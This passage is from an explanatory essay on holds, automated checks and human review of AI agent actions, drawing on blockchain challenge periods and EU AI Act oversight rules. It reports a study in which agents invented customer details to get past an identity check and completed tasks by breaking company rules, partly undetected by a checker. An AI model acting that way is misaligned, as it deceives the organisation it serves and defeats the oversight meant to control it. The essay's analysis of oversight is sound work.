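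Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, far more than a good agent would produce. If only 2% were invalid in real use, then out of 1,000 commands the check would flag 19 of the 20 bad ones and about 69 of the 980 good ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. Users would soon learn to ignore them. To avoid this, Althoubi blocks a command only if it is malformed or calls a program that doesn't exist. These two tests caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Failing the third test only triggers a warning.

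Althoubi also tested code edits on files that change before the edit is applied. For example, an agent may propose to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, and somebody else may then add a line near the top. In the tests, a shift of one line made such edits corrupt 99.1% of files without any error message. A safer method looks for the surrounding text and makes no change if it can't find a clear match. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but on files that had changed it applied only 51% of single edits, compared with 98% for a looser method. An approval may therefore no longer be valid after a wait, and the system should check again just before release.

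None of these checks can show whether an action is a good idea, since a valid command can delete the wrong folder. Sah and colleagues tried to go further with a checker that compares each action with the company's rules. They report that it intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but that the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

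The same agents did no better without the checker (between 0% and 2.6%), so it didn't cause that failure. They often invented customer details to get past an identity check, and after a block they rarely found a permitted way to finish. The 94% also looks too high. One model still completed about a fifth of its shop tasks by breaking a rule, and the three-rejection default was too rare to explain this, so the checker probably approved many violations. Both models were small, and stronger ones may recover better from a block.

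Automatic checks should run when the work is submitted, because a blocked agent needs time to find another way to do it. A check that runs just before the decision can only stop the work. If the decision is due at 6 p.m. and the check runs at noon, the agent or a person has six hours to repair the work.

### Challenge periods

Some blockchain systems hold withdrawals for a while, then approve them unless somebody objects. Networks called optimistic rollups process transactions separately from Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and then post the results there. Ethereum doesn't recalculate the results, so anyone who withdraws money from the rollup to Ethereum has to wait, usually for about a week, while others can recalculate them and challenge a false one.

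Recalculating the results takes far less than a week. The rest of the week allows for computer failures and for attackers who try to keep a challenge from being recorded. The design needs only one honest watcher, but that watcher has to be online, have the data and be able to submit a challenge. Extra watchers add little protection if they all run the same faulty program, just as a second approver adds little by reading the same forged email.

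A waiting period can also exist without a working check. Until June 2024, users of Optimism, one of the largest of these networks, waited a week for withdrawals even though the public had no working way to challenge a false result. They had to trust the network's operators to step in.

Watching for fraud may not pay, either. Suppose it costs $200 a month and a successful challenge earns $50,000. A watcher who wants only the reward should stop if the monthly chance of fraud is below 0.4%. Good watchers deter fraud, which makes watching less profitable. Reviewers of a reliable AI system face much the same problem. They can go months without finding anything, so the organisation has to pay them for looking, whether or not they find errors.

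If an AI system proposes to cut somebody's benefits, a government office could allow a challenge period by sending the claimant a letter and waiting 30 days before making the cut. That works if the claimant opens the letter and understands it, but someone in hospital may not reply, and the cut would go ahead unreviewed. The office would need to know that somebody able to object has seen the decision before it treats silence as agreement, and it may have to appoint a reviewer for claimants who don't reply.

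Rollup users who can't wait a week for their money can instead pay a fee to a third party, which checks the results itself, gives them the money at once, and waits in their place. This moves the risk to someone who is able to judge it.

### What holds cost

Holding a change for review can also do harm. If one of the 60 software changes closes a security hole that attackers are already using, leaving it until 6 p.m. gives them several more hours. The reviewers could take that change first, which would cut its wait to about six minutes and delay each of the others by the same amount. To keep every team from calling its work urgent, the company could allow only two or three requests to go first each day and later check whether each was justified.

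Review can also put a company behind its rivals, but the delay doesn't grow as long as the reviewers can keep up. If a company releases daily and each review takes six hours, each change comes out six hours later, and the company still releases as many changes each week. In a market where a few hours decide who wins, a company may lose if it is the only one that reviews, so a rule that binds its rivals too would work better. In share trading, where seconds matter, it is only practical to review the limits that the system must obey.

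Reviewers may leave the work until the last ten minutes of a hold and then approve it with little scrutiny. A longer hold wouldn't solve this, because they could start later. The organisation should name a reviewer when the hold begins and record when that person opens the work. Releasing the work as soon as the review is complete also helps, because it gives the authors a reason to press for an early start. They might also press for quick approval, so the planted errors are still necessary.

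### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The provider, usually the developer, must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

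The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a default outcome for when time runs out. Someone with ten seconds per case could hardly oversee a system effectively, but a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is enough.

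The rules are more specific for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Seeing the AI's score first may lead both people to the same mistake, so a careful organisation would have each of them compare the images before showing them the score.

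The law allows police to run some searches of recorded footage before the searches are reviewed. Officers looking for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the officers must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. Deleting the data can't undo an arrest, but the law also forbids police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based only on the match.

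These oversight duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as machinery.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases they get and when the work arrives. The closest the Act comes to regulating those decisions is its requirement to give overseers "necessary support".
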